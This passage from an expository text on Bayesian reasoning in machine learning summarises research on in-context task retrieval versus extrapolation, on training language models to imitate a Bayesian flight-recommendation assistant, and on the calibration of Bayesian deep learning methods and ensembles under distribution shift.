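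In the first mode, Bayesian task retrieval, the network acts as if it had a posterior over the dice from its training and averages their predictions. In the second, extrapolative task learning, it relies on statistics of the current sequence, such as how often each face has come up. With coins instead of dice, a retrieving network trained only on rates of 0.3 and 0.6 would make the same mistake as the system above, while an extrapolating one would count 50 heads in 100 flips and predict a rate of about 0.5. Yan and colleagues describe the second mode as Bayes' rule with an uninformative prior over all possible tasks, so both modes can be Bayesian but differ in which hypotheses they allow.

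To find out when each mode appears, the researchers gave three main tasks 90% of the training sequences and divided the rest among a varying number of rarer tasks. Retrieval described the networks better early in training and when there were few rare tasks. Extrapolation described them better later in training when there were many rare tasks, and those networks also did better on tasks outside their training. Making the networks wider only delayed the switch from retrieval to extrapolation. When the researchers kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the switch disappeared over the range they could test, which suggests that networks extrapolate when they have too little data on each task to memorise it.

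The two modes can coexist in one network, using nearly perpendicular sets of directions in its activations. Yan and colleagues removed each set in turn and measured how much of the benefit of seeing earlier examples was lost:

| Experiment | Without retrieval directions: main tasks | Without retrieval directions: new tasks | Without extrapolation directions: main tasks | Without extrapolation directions: new tasks |
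|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means the predictions became worse than they would have been with no examples. The result is strong because each removal badly damaged one kind of task and barely affected the other.

However, the new tasks belonged to the same families as the old ones. A new die had a new bias, but its rolls were still independent, so counting faces still worked. The account also failed for sequences containing hidden strings of matched brackets, where the network has to remember the whole string of brackets so far because a short summary isn't enough. In 11 of 12 pretrained language models, activations for unfamiliar word tasks likewise lay mostly outside the directions for familiar ones, but the researchers didn't test whether the models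 used those directions.

### Teaching a language model to update

A designer can also use an explicit Bayesian program as a teacher. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a simulated flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It is then told which one the user wanted. The user's preferences stay the same, so a good assistant should improve over the rounds.

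The researchers built a Bayesian Assistant that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 possible sets of preferences and updates them after every choice. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary language model, stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro rose only from 45% to 51%. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may do much better without special training.

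Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong ones. For comparison, they trained other copies on recommendations that were always right. They tested both on flights, on hotels, and on a shopping task with real product descriptions, without any training on the last two. These are the accuracies after the final round:

| Model | Source of training recommendations | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
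|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | No extra training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Always right | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | No extra training | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Always right | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian Assistant | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No extra training | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Always right | 53% | 48% | 66% |
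| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian Assistant | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones, than from right answers, because the guesses follow from the evidence. In the first rounds, nobody could infer the right flight from that evidence, so a model trained on right answers has to imitate choices it couldn't have worked out from what it has seen.

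The skill clearly transferred, though the Bayesian teacher helped less on shopping, the least similar task. Compared with training on correct answers, using the Bayesian teacher added 9 to 13 percentage points on hotels and 3 to 12 on shopping. For Qwen, either kind of training produced nearly all of the improvement on shopping. Training directly on shopping data worked even better.

The shopping task also shows why teaching a language model might be worthwhile. Nobody had a Bayesian program for the task, because shoppers' possible preferences are too numerous and too hard to specify. Even for flights, the number of preference sets grows quickly as features are added. Four features with five levels of preference each give the 624 sets (excluding the user with no preferences), and eight would give 390,624.

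The explicit program, the Bayesian Assistant, also did worse than the models trained on it when 500 people replaced the simulated users. Accuracy fell for every system because people often chose flights that didn't match their stated preferences. The Assistant was built to assume that choices always follow preferences, so one careless choice could count heavily against the right hypothesis. It also gave a preference for expensive flights the same prior probability as a preference for cheap ones. A designer could probably fix both assumptions, but only after noticing them.

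*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of the trained models, mainly Gemma. The model trained with the Bayesian teacher agreed with the Bayesian Assistant on 84% of flight recommendations, and the model trained on correct answers agreed on 69%. When the researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user and put those beliefs into the Assistant's formula for choosing a flight, agreement rose to 86% and 78%, respectively. The first model was therefore using nearly all of what the probes could find, while the second did not use some of the information it had about the user.

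Changing the beliefs inside the first model also changed its recommendations, mostly in the right direction. This hardly happened in the second model. The models agreed with the Assistant about as often when one of a user's choices was random, but less often when three were. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flights, so it remains unknown whether the same internal beliefs explain the better results on hotels and shopping.

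### Calibration when the data change

Neither explicit Bayesian methods nor ordinary networks are consistently better calibrated when conditions change. Most recent comparisons involve Bayesian neural networks, which replace a single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights and average the resulting predictions. Finding the exact posterior takes far too much computation, so researchers compare approximations.

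Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine of these on recordings of sleeping rodents. The networks learned to label sleep stages in normal mice from one source. The researchers then tested them on five other sets of recordings, which came from narcoleptic mice, other laboratories and rats. These are some of the results for two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU:

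| Method | Brier score on shifted data: U-Sleep | Brier score on shifted data: CNN-GRU | Detecting shifted recordings (AUROC): U-Sleep | Detecting shifted recordings (AUROC): CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Distribution over last layer's weights (Laplace) | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Separate distribution for every weight (variational) | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
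| Ten ordinary networks (deep ensemble) | 0.162 | 0.187 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ten networks, each with a distribution over weights (MultiSWAG) | 0.165 | 0.193 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On familiar mice, the ordinary networks scored 0.094 and 0.081, so the shift more than doubled their error. The Laplace method made no visible difference. Averaging ten networks helped most, whether or not each had a distribution over its weights. The deep ensemble is ten ordinary networks with different random starting weights, though Sørensen and colleagues count it as approximate Bayesian averaging. Its success is therefore weak evidence that explicit probabilities over weights help.

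They also tested two older programs that contain an explicit hidden Markov model of how sleep stages follow one another. These were the best at detecting shifted recordings, with AUROCs of 0.88 for Spindle and 0.86 for Somnotate, but their probabilities scored less well. Somnotate had the worst Brier score of all on the shifted data, 0.320. Spindle's was 0.199, better than either single network's, but it did worse than both networks on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

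Other comparisons are just as mixed. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) found that large ensembles of ordinary networks beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025), a method based on Gaussian processes had the best calibration under shift on a regression task, but the methods performed similarly on a classification task.

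Rankings can reverse even without a shift. Zhan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200. Testing on one dataset at one size could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

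The best method in a comparison may still be badly calibrated. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble had a calibration error of 0.007 on ordinary photographs and 0.206 on heavily corrupted ones, yet it did better than the other methods tested.

Recalibrating on familiar data doesn't solve this. The usual technique, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single constant fitted to past cases, which contain no information about the new conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence.

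In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 ordinary networks for eight tasks, including reading mammograms from different scanners. Ensembles built from large pretrained models had the best calibration. Including a few unrelated pictures during recalibration helped single networks, but changes that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. A hospital that is about to replace its scanner might therefore choose a different method from a hospital that expects to keep its scanner.

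These experiments provide little evidence about hand-built models such as Mr Holmes's belief network. A probability distribution over a neural network's weights obeys the rules of probability, but no single weight represents the scanner or the species of animal.
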